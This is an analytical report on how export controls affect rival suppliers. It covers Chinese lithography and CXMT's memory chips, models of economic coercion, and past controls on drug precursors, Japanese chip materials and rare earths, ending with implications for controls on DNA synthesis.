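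Accounts differ on how far along the machines are. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that chip factories had begun testing them. Potkin's source expected the design to need further testing. Tom's Hardware saw no evidence of mass production and noted that SMEE's 2023 machine left none of the usual traces, such as procurement records or job advertisements. The evidence that a machine is on trial is stronger. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine, which the newspaper compared with a model that ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC aimed to bring it into production from 2027.

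JP Morgan analysts warned that producing a handful of machines is very different from producing equipment that stays reliable over thousands of wafer runs. Aishengna has not released figures on how accurately its machine aligns repeated exposures.

Even so, twenty machines a year could be useful as replacements. At the failure rates in the earlier example, China would lose 17 of its 340 DUV machines in the first year if repairs continued, and 85 if repairs stopped. Twenty equally good Chinese machines would be enough to replace all 17, but less than a quarter of the 85.

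Aishengna also depends on Japan, which belongs to the regime. Many of its critical components come from there, and late deliveries have limited production to about five machines in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Japan could therefore slow Aishengna by controlling exports of those parts, but only until Chinese companies learn to make them.

Aishengna won't lack customers, because since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic makers. Chinese tools made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, but only 18% of their lithography purchases. Most of that 18% was for older chips and for packaging.

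Dry lithography machines from SMEE, a company in business since 2002, seem to be the only Chinese lithography machines in volume use. They print coarser patterns than immersion machines, which have water under the lens. SMEE claims that chipmakers have processed more than 10 million wafers with its dry machines and that the machines are available over 92% of the time, according to *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in the state newspaper Global Times.

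### ChangXin Memory's route to HBM3E

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started in Hefei in 2016 and is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. A 2024 Tom's Hardware article, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, relayed a report that the company was making HBM2 about two years earlier than expected. In December 2024, Rhodium Group still treated this as a rumour.

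HBM3, the next generation, took longer. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei. CXMT planned to produce HBM3 in volume in 2026 and finish developing its successor, HBM3E, in 2027, which would leave it three to four years behind the leaders. Citing a Korean report, Mujtaba wrote in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had missed its HBM3 target for the first half of 2026 and was buying only enough supplies for samples.

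CXMT then brought HBM3E production forward. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips* called this risk production, a trial stage with very low yields, and said high-volume production could be weeks away. That was too optimistic. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two people who said only 20 to 30% of the chips were usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. It also reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year.

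In tests, the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The new product may be close to what the company had meant to sell as HBM3, which may explain how it could be late with HBM3 but early with HBM3E. The latest reports show no further advance. In November, Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies said in The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) that CXMT could not yet mass-produce HBM profitably.

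CXMT can tolerate such a poor yield more easily because HBM is scarce. An HBM3E die covers about 110 square millimetres, so a wafer holds roughly 550 of them, enough for 69 stacks of eight. If a quarter of the stacks work, CXMT gets 17 per wafer, while SK Hynix would get 48. CXMT could instead use the wafer for ordinary memory, which earned it $17.8 billion in the third quarter. At a capacity of 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, that is $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer. To earn as much from HBM, it would need to charge about $1,150 to $1,700 a stack, excluding the cost of stacking. CXMT's dies are probably larger than its rivals', which could raise that price by another half. Even then, it would be well below the $4,000 that a Shenzhen broker quoted for smuggled memory.

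CXMT's output could also become significant. If it used 10,000 wafers a month, or 3 to 5% of its capacity, to make HBM3E, a 25% yield would give about 2 million stacks a year. That is enough for roughly 250,000 processors with eight stacks each. Nobody has published how many wafers CXMT has set aside for HBM3E, and it may not have enough stacking equipment for 10,000 a month.

The table shows the stage that each Chinese effort had reached by late November 2026.

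| Effort | Stage | Next step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Laboratory result: light since early 2025, no chips | Working chips by 2028 (official target) or 2030 (insiders) | Two anonymous people, Reuters |
| EUV light sources | Laboratory result: about 100 watts at Harbin, 15 at Langdao Silex | Langdao Silex on sale in three to five years | Mostly the developers' own figures |
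| Aishengna immersion machines | Working product, on trial | About 20 machines in 2027 | Anonymous sources; no published performance |
| SMEE dry machines | Volume | Better accuracy and speed | Company claims, Global Times |
| CXMT HBM2 | Volume, reportedly since 2024 | None reported | Press report that Rhodium Group called a rumour |
| CXMT HBM3 | Working product: samples in October 2025 | Volume, postponed from early 2026 | Unnamed industry sources |
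| CXMT HBM3E | Working product: 20 to 30% yield | Limited production by the end of 2026 | Two anonymous people, Reuters |

### Why memory moved faster than lithography

CXMT could buy the machines it needed to make HBM, which doesn't require the newest lithography. It ordered equipment from American and Japanese firms when it began preparing for production. Applied Materials and Lam Research received export licences to supply it, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT had to learn a difficult process but had good tools, while Aishengna and the Shenzhen team have to build the tools themselves, partly from components that foreign companies may not sell them.

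The company could also build on its ordinary memory business, which brought in 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. Its stock market listing in July raised 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion). Lithography start-ups have few sales and depend on the state or investors for funding.

Memory makers also learn faster than lithography companies. A factory that starts 200,000 wafers a month can try a change, measure the result and try again within months, while a company that builds five lithography machines a year has only those five to learn from. Mistakes in memory also do the customer less harm. A chip designer can test a memory stack and reject it, but a chipmaker that relies on a bad lithography machine loses wafers that have already been through weeks of processing.

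CXMT's head start has limits. Daniel Kim of the investment bank Macquarie estimates that CXMT is about two generations behind in ordinary DRAM and gets only about 65% as much memory from each wafer as the leaders do. Samsung was already selling HBM4 in July 2026. CXMT also depends on foreign tools, which leaves it vulnerable if the regime cuts off sales or repairs. Khawaja says Chinese toolmakers face patents, long validation periods and customers who need very stable machines. But they are making progress in etching. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools, booked record orders in the first nine months of 2026, about 60% of them from memory makers.

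### Do controls speed up rivals?

Rhodium Group argued in December 2024 that American controls had accelerated China's campaign to make its own chips and chipmaking tools. Sales at the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of 30% or more in each of the previous nine quarters, roughly the period since the controls of October 2022. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center made a similar argument about Aishengna in 2026, telling Sterling that the controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* also attributes China's growing self-sufficiency to tighter controls, along with demand for computing power, though the newspaper is state-run and has an obvious interest in making foreign controls look futile.

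CSIS replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. A 2006 national science plan already treated lithography as a strategic technology, and SMEE and CXMT both existed before Washington began pressing the Netherlands over EUV in 2018. It is less clear whether China's EUV project predates the controls. Reuters dates the project and the recruitment of engineers abroad to about 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China and the United States restricted sales to Huawei.

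Rhodium Group's sales figures don't show why Chinese toolmakers grew, because foreign toolmakers' sales to China also rose sharply over the same period. Chinese toolmakers may have grown mainly because their customers were building factories at a record pace and stockpiling equipment.

People in this dispute also confuse effort with results. A control can lead a government to spend more and chipmakers to accept worse machines, yet still delay a domestic supplier by cutting off parts, tools and foreign engineers. Reuters' sources close to the EUV project, who have no obvious reason to make US policy look good, said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips.

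Comparing kinds of equipment that governments controlled at different times would give better evidence. If controls speed up substitution, the Chinese share of purchases in each category should start rising faster after its control began, compared with categories that stayed uncontrolled. Market shares in 2025 don't show this. Chinese makers had more than 40% of the domestic market in etching and deposition but 18% in lithography, where the controls started earliest. But lithography equipment is also the hardest to build, so the change in share after each rule would be more informative than the level.

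Chipmakers' purchasing records would also help. If SMIC turned down Chinese machines before 2022 that it would accept now, the controls are probably the reason, although the rule that chipmakers buy half of their new equipment at home could have the same effect. China also came to dominate solar panels and flat-panel displays without a foreign ban of this kind, so fast growth in a favoured industry doesn't prove that controls caused it.

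HBM is a small test of how controls affect new suppliers. CXMT was reportedly making HBM2 and developing HBM3E in 2024, so the American rule of December 2024 did not prompt this work, though Chinese buyers had been expecting such a rule since early that year. After the rule, the shortage changed what customers would accept, and CXMT is going ahead at a yield of 20 to 30% because Chinese chip designers can't get enough foreign memory. The control seems to have sped up the start of production more than it improved the technology, since the product still performs like the older generation.

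An export control can reduce chip output for years even if it speeds up the development of a rival supplier. Suppose Chinese factories want 100 machines a year and, without a control, would buy foreign ones until domestic makers could supply them all in 2038. A control imposed in 2026 brings that date forward to 2032. The factories are short of machines from 2026 to 2032, and after that they can buy as many as they would have without the control. The countries imposing the control lose sales until 2038, and from 2032 to 2038 they also lose the power to cut off supply in a crisis. A government that wants fewer AI chips made in the next few years may accept those losses, but one that wants to save its leverage for a war or a blockade has reason to wait.

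### New suppliers inside the regime

New suppliers in the United States or Japan make an input less concentrated without creating a way around the control, provided that their governments apply it. For example, if Micron, the American HBM maker, left the market, SK Hynix and Samsung would split sales about 60 to 40, and the Herfindahl index would rise from about 3,900 to 5,200 by company and from about 7,200 to 10,000 by country. The amount of advanced HBM that China could legally buy would not change, because American rules bind all three companies.

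An EUV light source from the Japanese company Gigaphoton reached 118 watts in a ten-minute test in late 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML makes its own sources, so Gigaphoton would need another machine maker as its customer. Canon sells machines for nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into the coating on the wafer instead of projecting it with light. The method is unproven for advanced chips, but Rhodium Group noted that it could eventually let Chinese factories get around the limits on DUV machines. The US government imposed export controls on nanoimprint equipment in December 2024, before Chinese factories had acquired many of the machines, as they had with DUV.

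Another supplier can still weaken a control in practice, because a rival can recruit its engineers and brokers can resell its parts. The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains components from two Japanese companies that never sold an EUV machine.

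## Earlier controls on inputs and how long they held

China is funding its own lithography machines and memory while it can't rely on buying foreign ones. Other buyers have lost access to an input and had to choose between building a replacement and waiting for trade to resume. Some replaced the supplier within months, while others still depended on the same country fifteen years later.

### When a replacement is worth building

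A buyer that depends on one foreign source benefits from a replacement mainly in the years when that source stops selling. A simple estimate of the benefit is

value of a replacement = p × L × T

A replacement for the input is worth building if it costs less than p × L × T, where p is the yearly chance of being cut off, L is the loss in a year without the input, and T is the number of years the buyer considers. If L is $5 billion and T is 10, the replacement is worth $5 billion when p is 0.1. A control that makes the cut-off certain raises p to 1 and the value to $50 billion. The buyer can then justify spending ten times as much, even though the replacement is no easier to build.

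The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value if p = 0.1 | Value if the cut-off is certain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| The replacement takes four years to build | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| A cut-off, once it starts, lasts for the rest of the ten years | About $21 billion | $50 billion |
| The replacement costs $1 billion a year more to run than imports | Minus $5 billion | $40 billion |

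The risk of a permanent cut-off justifies much more spending than the risk of a single bad year, because a 10% yearly chance of a permanent cut-off means about four lost years in ten on average. Running costs weaken the case for spending. If a buyer's replacement costs $1 billion a year more than imports, it is worth running only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 20%. A plant that is worth running during a cut-off can therefore lose money as soon as trade resumes.

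The losses from a cut-off are often spread over many firms, none of which would pay for a replacement alone. If a cut-off would cost ten firms $500 million a year each, a 10% chance of one makes a replacement worth $500 million to each firm over ten years, or $5 billion in total. A replacement that costs $3 billion is then worth building for the ten together but not for any one of them. This is one reason governments so often pay.

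### Reducing dependence before a threat

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models governments that act before anyone has cut off their inputs. One country, the hegemon, can threaten to withhold inputs from foreign firms unless they accept its demands for payments, trade restrictions or political concessions. A firm complies if that costs it less than losing the inputs. The hegemon's power is the difference between what the firm earns with access and without it.

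Other governments know this and can narrow the gap in advance by subsidising a domestic alternative or limiting the use of the hegemon's product. In the simplest version of the model, which is about financial services such as payment systems, each country does best by cutting itself off from the hegemon's system entirely. They all end up worse off than if nobody had made threats or built defences, because a payment system is more useful with more users and each national system is small.

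Economies of scale also helped make ASML the only supplier of EUV chipmaking machines, and they make ASML expensive to replace.

Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon can gain by limiting its own ability to coerce, for example through an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, so they stay dependent. In the replacement calculation, such a limit lowers p. It would have little effect on a buyer that has already lost access, as Chinese chipmakers have to EUV machines, but it could matter more to companies in allied countries. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that expects Washington to claim authority over any machine with American parts has a reason to design those parts out.

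The model also shows why the last few percentage points of control over an input are worth so much. Clayton and colleagues use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. For such a function, if suppliers with a share s of the buyer's spending stop selling and σ is above 1,

cost afterwards / cost before = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 3, the cost of the input changes as follows:

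| Share of supply cut off | Cost compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 85% | 2.6 times |
| 95% | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 10 times |

A buyer that reduces its dependence from 95% to 85% removes more than half of the extra cost of a cut-off, while going from 60% to 50% removes less than a third. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few inputs, without breaking up world trade. The formula holds only if the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price, which is a strong assumption for specialised inputs. A second supplier with 5% of the market helps little in the first year if it needs four years to expand.

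Import shares are also an imperfect measure of dependence. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recounts the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes if trade stopped. His own empirical work, and nearly everyone's since, used trade flows as a proxy. The Herfindahl index goes back to a measure of trade concentration that he proposed in 1945. Two inputs with the same index can differ greatly in how quickly a buyer could replace them, and the record of past controls is one of the few ways to find out.

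### Methamphetamine precursors

Precursors are chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and many also have lawful uses in medicine. Governments control them because the companies that sell them are fewer and easier to find than the drug makers. Governments control chipmaking machines for the same reason.

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*. The closures were sudden, so changes in the following months are easier to attribute to them than to slow trends in drug use.

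| Outcome | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions related to amphetamines | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55% | Not given |
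| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | None needed |

If admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had already urged researchers to calculate this total and not just the first drop. They also pointed out that nobody had compared the benefits of precursor rules with the costs. Lawful sellers still have paperwork to do, and patients still have fewer products to choose from, long after traffickers have adapted.

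Reuter and Caulkins checked the effect of the 1995 measures against other data, with mixed results. Emergency departments nationwide recorded 31% fewer mentions of methamphetamine, while mentions of other drugs rose by 6%, so a general change in drug use can't explain the fall. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But a government price series showed no increase in 1995, and a household survey showed no fall in the number of new users. A noisy national series might not show a four-month price rise that occurred mostly in the West, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the tripling in price as exact.

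The effect of the closures is also hard to separate from that of a federal precursor rule that took effect a few months later. Different studies credit the rule with a 48% drop in Californian hospital admissions and the closures with a 50% drop, but they are probably measuring the same drop.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor measures, most of them American and 33 of them aimed at methamphetamine. They judged 14 measures effective and 23 ineffective. The results differ by the point in the supply chain:

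| Target | Measures | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that police or regulators shut down | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |

The measures worked best where there were the fewest sellers, as advocates of upstream controls would expect. The numbers are small, though, and the agencies presumably closed those two companies because they already knew how much the companies were supplying. Some of the measures that failed covered chemicals that producers weren't using, and others affected home laboratories while the large producers carried on. In the remaining cases, producers found new sources or routes.

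When American laws restricted cold medicines used to make methamphetamine in 2004 to 2006, producers abroad filled much of the gap. After states restricted the medicines, police found 36% fewer laboratories, but the drug's price, its consumption and the number of arrests didn't change. One study in the review, by Freylejer and Orr, estimated that the laws raised American producers' costs by 114 to 190%. The imported share of the drug then rose from around 60% to 75–85% near the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the places farthest from it. These imports cancelled 62 to 83% of the price rise that the laws would otherwise have caused.

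Mexico tightened its rules from 2005 and banned the main precursor in 2008. Producers there switched to a different chemical, which made weaker methamphetamine. Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues (2013), in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, found that one type associated with the alternative made up about 4% of American samples before the controls and about 37% in 2010. The most potent type became much rarer, then partly recovered, but only in the West. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the change made a sizeable part of the American supply less harmful.

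The substitute then became cheaper and purer. According to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, a decade after Mexico began its controls, while average purity rose from 56% to 92%. A researcher who testified to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) described almost all methamphetamine on the American market as pure. Potency also depends on the type of the drug, so these figures don't prove that the replacement fully matched the original.

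Traffickers had made similar changes in the 1990s, according to a DEA paper summarised by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. They turned to substitute precursors and diverted shipments from domestic and foreign distributors. The Swiss, Czech and Indian governments were cooperating closely with the United States at the time.

One American control on a substitute chemical did last. In 1989 the United States began regulating a chemical used in making cocaine, and according to Giommoni and colleagues the price of cocaine rose by 36%. The effect lasted one to two years. American production and exports of a close substitute for the chemical surged in the early 2000s, and in 2006 the government regulated that as well. The price of cocaine doubled, purity fell by 35% and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. These changes had barely reversed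 when the data ended five to eight years later. Other pressures on cocaine in those years, including from the Colombian and Mexican authorities, may explain part of the change. The comparison still suggests that a control lasts longer when the government keeps extending it to the substitutes that producers adopt.

### Japan's licences for chip materials

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter rules for exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens), photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans chips. The rules took effect three days later and also covered related technology. According to Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures*, exporters could no longer use bulk licences and had to apply for each export separately. Japan's trade ministry said trust between the two countries had been "significantly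 harmed," the news agency BSS reported. South Korean courts had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the war.

Japan's hydrogen fluoride shipments to South Korea nearly stopped after it tightened export controls in July 2019, although *Japan-South Korean Tensions Exacerbates Global Trade Conflicts*, from Citi, noted at the time that the controls were not a ban. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan exported 479 tons in July, 83.7% less than in June, which implies about 2,900 tons in June. *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea* (Kim, 2019) dates the first approval under the new rules to late August, so most of the July exports must have left in the first three days of the month or fallen outside the rules. Japan had already approved two shipments of photoresist by late August, and it relaxed the rules for photoresist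 in December.

Chip production didn't suffer. ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper, reported after 100 days that Samsung and SK Hynix had had no setbacks, and that the photoresist rule covered only the type used in EUV machines. A Korean newspaper had some reason to present this as a national success, but neither company reported lost output.

Import shares changed very differently for the three materials. The figures for early 2019 come from CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019). Citi gives 46% for hydrogen fluoride instead of 44%. The later figures are rounded from South Korean trade data published when the dispute ended.

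| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, January to May 2019 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | Under 10% |
| Photoresist | 92% | Roughly three-quarters |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | About a third, but for a broader customs category in which Japan had about 45% in 2018 |

Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest to replace because more than half already came from outside Japan. A second ETNews report, from later in 2019, describes a rapid fall in imports from Japan and a large increase from China. Chinese firms also make the raw acid that others refine into the pure grade. South Korea therefore replaced much of its dependence on Japan with greater dependence on China and more production at home.

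South Korea had a strong financial reason to find another source of hydrogen fluoride. It spent well under $100 million a year on Japanese supplies of the chemical and exported about $94 billion worth of semiconductors in 2019. A month without chip exports would have cost nearly $8 billion in sales, so even a small chance of a real cut-off justified testing new suppliers. The government also put more than 2 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) into materials, parts and equipment in its 2020 budget.

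Those arguments applied equally to photoresist, yet Japan kept most of the market. Few other firms could make resist good enough for EUV, and Japan went on approving sales, so chipmakers had no urgent need to accept a worse product. Part of the apparent fall may also come from how customs records origin, because Samsung reportedly bought some EUV photoresist from a Japanese company's venture in Belgium, and customs officers would record it as Belgian.

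Global Trade Alert's database entry *Japan* gives 15 March 2023 as the end of the licensing rule, three years and eight months after it began. Japan withheld very little for most of that time, but its producers lost most of their South Korean sales of hydrogen fluoride. The buyers reduced their dependence because they now thought a cut-off was possible, as governments do in the model of Clayton and colleagues.

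### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2010, by US Geological Survey estimates, China mined about 130,000 of the world's 133,000 tonnes. That year it cut its export quota by about 40%, to roughly 30,000 tonnes. In September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, Japanese traders reported that shipments from China had stopped. Shipments resumed about two months later. Beijing denied ordering a halt, and researchers still disagree about how much trade the reported halt affected.

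Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by the middle of 2011. In response, magnet makers used less of the scarcest metals, smugglers took unrecorded material out of China, and investors funded new mines. The American company Molycorp spent more than a billion dollars reviving a mine at Mountain Pass in California. A Japanese state agency and a trading house provided $250 million for Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia. The United States, the European Union and Japan won a World Trade Organization case against China's quotas in 2014, and China dropped them at the start of 2015.

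By then prices had fallen most of the way back. Molycorp could not cover its costs and filed for bankruptcy in June 2015. Lynas survived because its Japanese lenders let it delay repayment. The difference fits the replacement calculation once a running cost is included. When buyers could get cheap Chinese metal again and the danger seemed past, a more expensive source was worth keeping only to someone who still put a high value on reducing the risk. The Japanese government did, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to around 60%.

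Worldwide, China's share depends on the stage of production:

| Stage | China's share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 97% | 2010 |
| Mining | 69% | 2024 |
| Refining, magnet metals | 91% | 2024 |
| Magnet production | 94% | 2024 |

The mining figures are from the Geological Survey and the others from the International Energy Agency. Output from mines outside China rose from about 3,000 tonnes a year to about 120,000, but much of the ore went to China for processing, including nearly all the output of Mountain Pass, which new owners had reopened. By the formula for a cut-off, with σ = 3, losing Chinese ore would have multiplied the cost of ore by 5.8 in 2010 and by 1.8 in 2024, but losing Chinese magnets in 2024 would still have multiplied the cost of magnets by about 4.

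Several advantages kept the later stages in China. Refining separates metals that are chemically almost identical, which takes hundreds of repeated steps and a lot of experience. It also leaves toxic and slightly radioactive waste, and for many years Chinese plants spent less on dealing with it. China's largest mine produces rare earths alongside iron ore, so the two products share costs. The government supported the industry for decades and merged it into a few large groups. The world market was worth only a few billion dollars a year, too little to attract many rivals when China could sell below their costs.

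China began using export controls more actively in 2023. It required licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, from August and banned exports of rare-earth processing technology in December. In April 2025, two days after the United States announced broad new tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. Exports recovered over the summer after the two governments reached a truce. In October China announced wider rules that would have covered some foreign goods with only traces of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new rules for a year.

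The 2010 scare led to new mines but very few refineries or magnet plants, so fifteen years later China could still stop production lines abroad within weeks. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense tried to address the problem that had ruined Molycorp. It bought a large stake in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. If the market price were $60, each 1,000 tonnes would cost the government $50 million. This is the kind of running cost included in the replacement calculation, and the state is paying it in advance.

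### What preserved or eroded each supplier's position

The cases differ in how easily buyers could substitute, how long new suppliers took to enter, how large the old supplier's cost advantage was, and who paid for the alternative.

| Case | Substitution | Entry time | Old supplier's cost advantage | State support | How long the effect or the share lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | New sources of the same chemicals; a different chemical after 2005 | Months | Small compared with the profits on the drug | None for the buyers | Price effect 4 months, others up to 18 |
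| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Good: over half came from elsewhere | Months | Small | South Korean funding | Japan's share fell below 10% in about three years |
| EUV photoresist, 2019 | Poor | Years | Mainly a lead in quality | South Korean funding | Japanese firms still dominate |
| Rare-earth mining, 2010 | Partial: buyers used less | Two to five years | Large | Japan for Lynas, little for Molycorp | China's share fell from 97% to 69% in 14 years |
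| Rare-earth refining and magnets | Poor | More than ten years | Large | China for its own industry; the United States from 2025 | China's share still above 90% in 2024 |

Initial supplier concentration is a poor guide to how long these controls held. Japan supplied 92% of South Korea's photoresist imports and kept most of that trade, but two companies that supplied half of a precursor market had lasting rivals within a year and a half. How easy the input was to make explains more, as does the price at which the old supplier was willing to sell again.

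EUV machines are most like EUV photoresist. In both markets, a few firms lead because of know-how that took decades to build, and customers reject slightly worse products. But South Korean chipmakers could still buy Japanese resist, so they never had to make a poor substitute work, whereas Chinese factories can't legally buy EUV machines. A machine is also much harder to copy than a chemical mixture.

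China defended its dominance in rare earths against a determined effort to end it by selling cheaply, which left rivals without customers. ASML can't do the same to a Chinese EUV company in China while the Dutch government refuses export licences, so the control protects the newcomer in its home market. The newcomer would face full competition from ASML only if it tried to sell abroad.

**High-bandwidth memory** falls between hydrogen fluoride and rare earths in how long the control has held. ChangXin Memory already made ordinary memory before the control, just as other suppliers already made hydrogen fluoride. Even so, replacing the restricted high-bandwidth memory is taking years rather than months. South Korea could turn to China for hydrogen fluoride, but Chinese chip designers have no comparable country to turn to because American rules bind all three established makers of high-bandwidth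 memory.

Memory also doesn't naturally attract more suppliers over time. According to the US International Trade Commission, about ten companies made 80% of the world's DRAM in 1995, and by 2014 three made more than 90%. Downturns had driven the others out or into mergers. The present shortage and the American control both shield ChangXin Memory from that kind of competition. If Washington lifted the control during a glut, or approved many more processors with foreign memory attached, Chinese buyers might abandon domestic memory as magnet makers abandoned Molycorp's metals. Beijing could pay to keep its supplier in business, as Tokyo did with Lynas, and it has more money and a stronger motive than Tokyo had.

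**DNA synthesis reagents** most resemble drug precursors. Both are consumables with large lawful markets and several suppliers in several countries. Measures on precursor wholesalers worked better than measures on retailers, which suggests asking the main reagent makers to check their customers rather than placing duties on every distributor. Neighbouring countries would have to take part, since Mexican imports reversed most of the American price rise.

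Even a partial cut in the supply of a drug prevents some hospital admissions, but a malicious buyer of DNA may need only one order. Drug traffickers order repeatedly and can pay for new sources out of their profits. A lone buyer of DNA has no such income, so they would probably find it harder to adapt than the quick recovery of the methamphetamine market suggests.

Benchtop DNA synthesizers have no close match, because every case here involved a material that buyers use up. The nearest is the 2006 rule on the cocaine chemical, which targeted an alternative that had begun to spread after the government restricted the usual route. Regulating synthesizers while screening of mail-order DNA improves would follow the same logic. But the 2006 rule worked even though exports of the chemical had already surged, because producers had to keep buying it, whereas a laboratory buys a synthesizer once.
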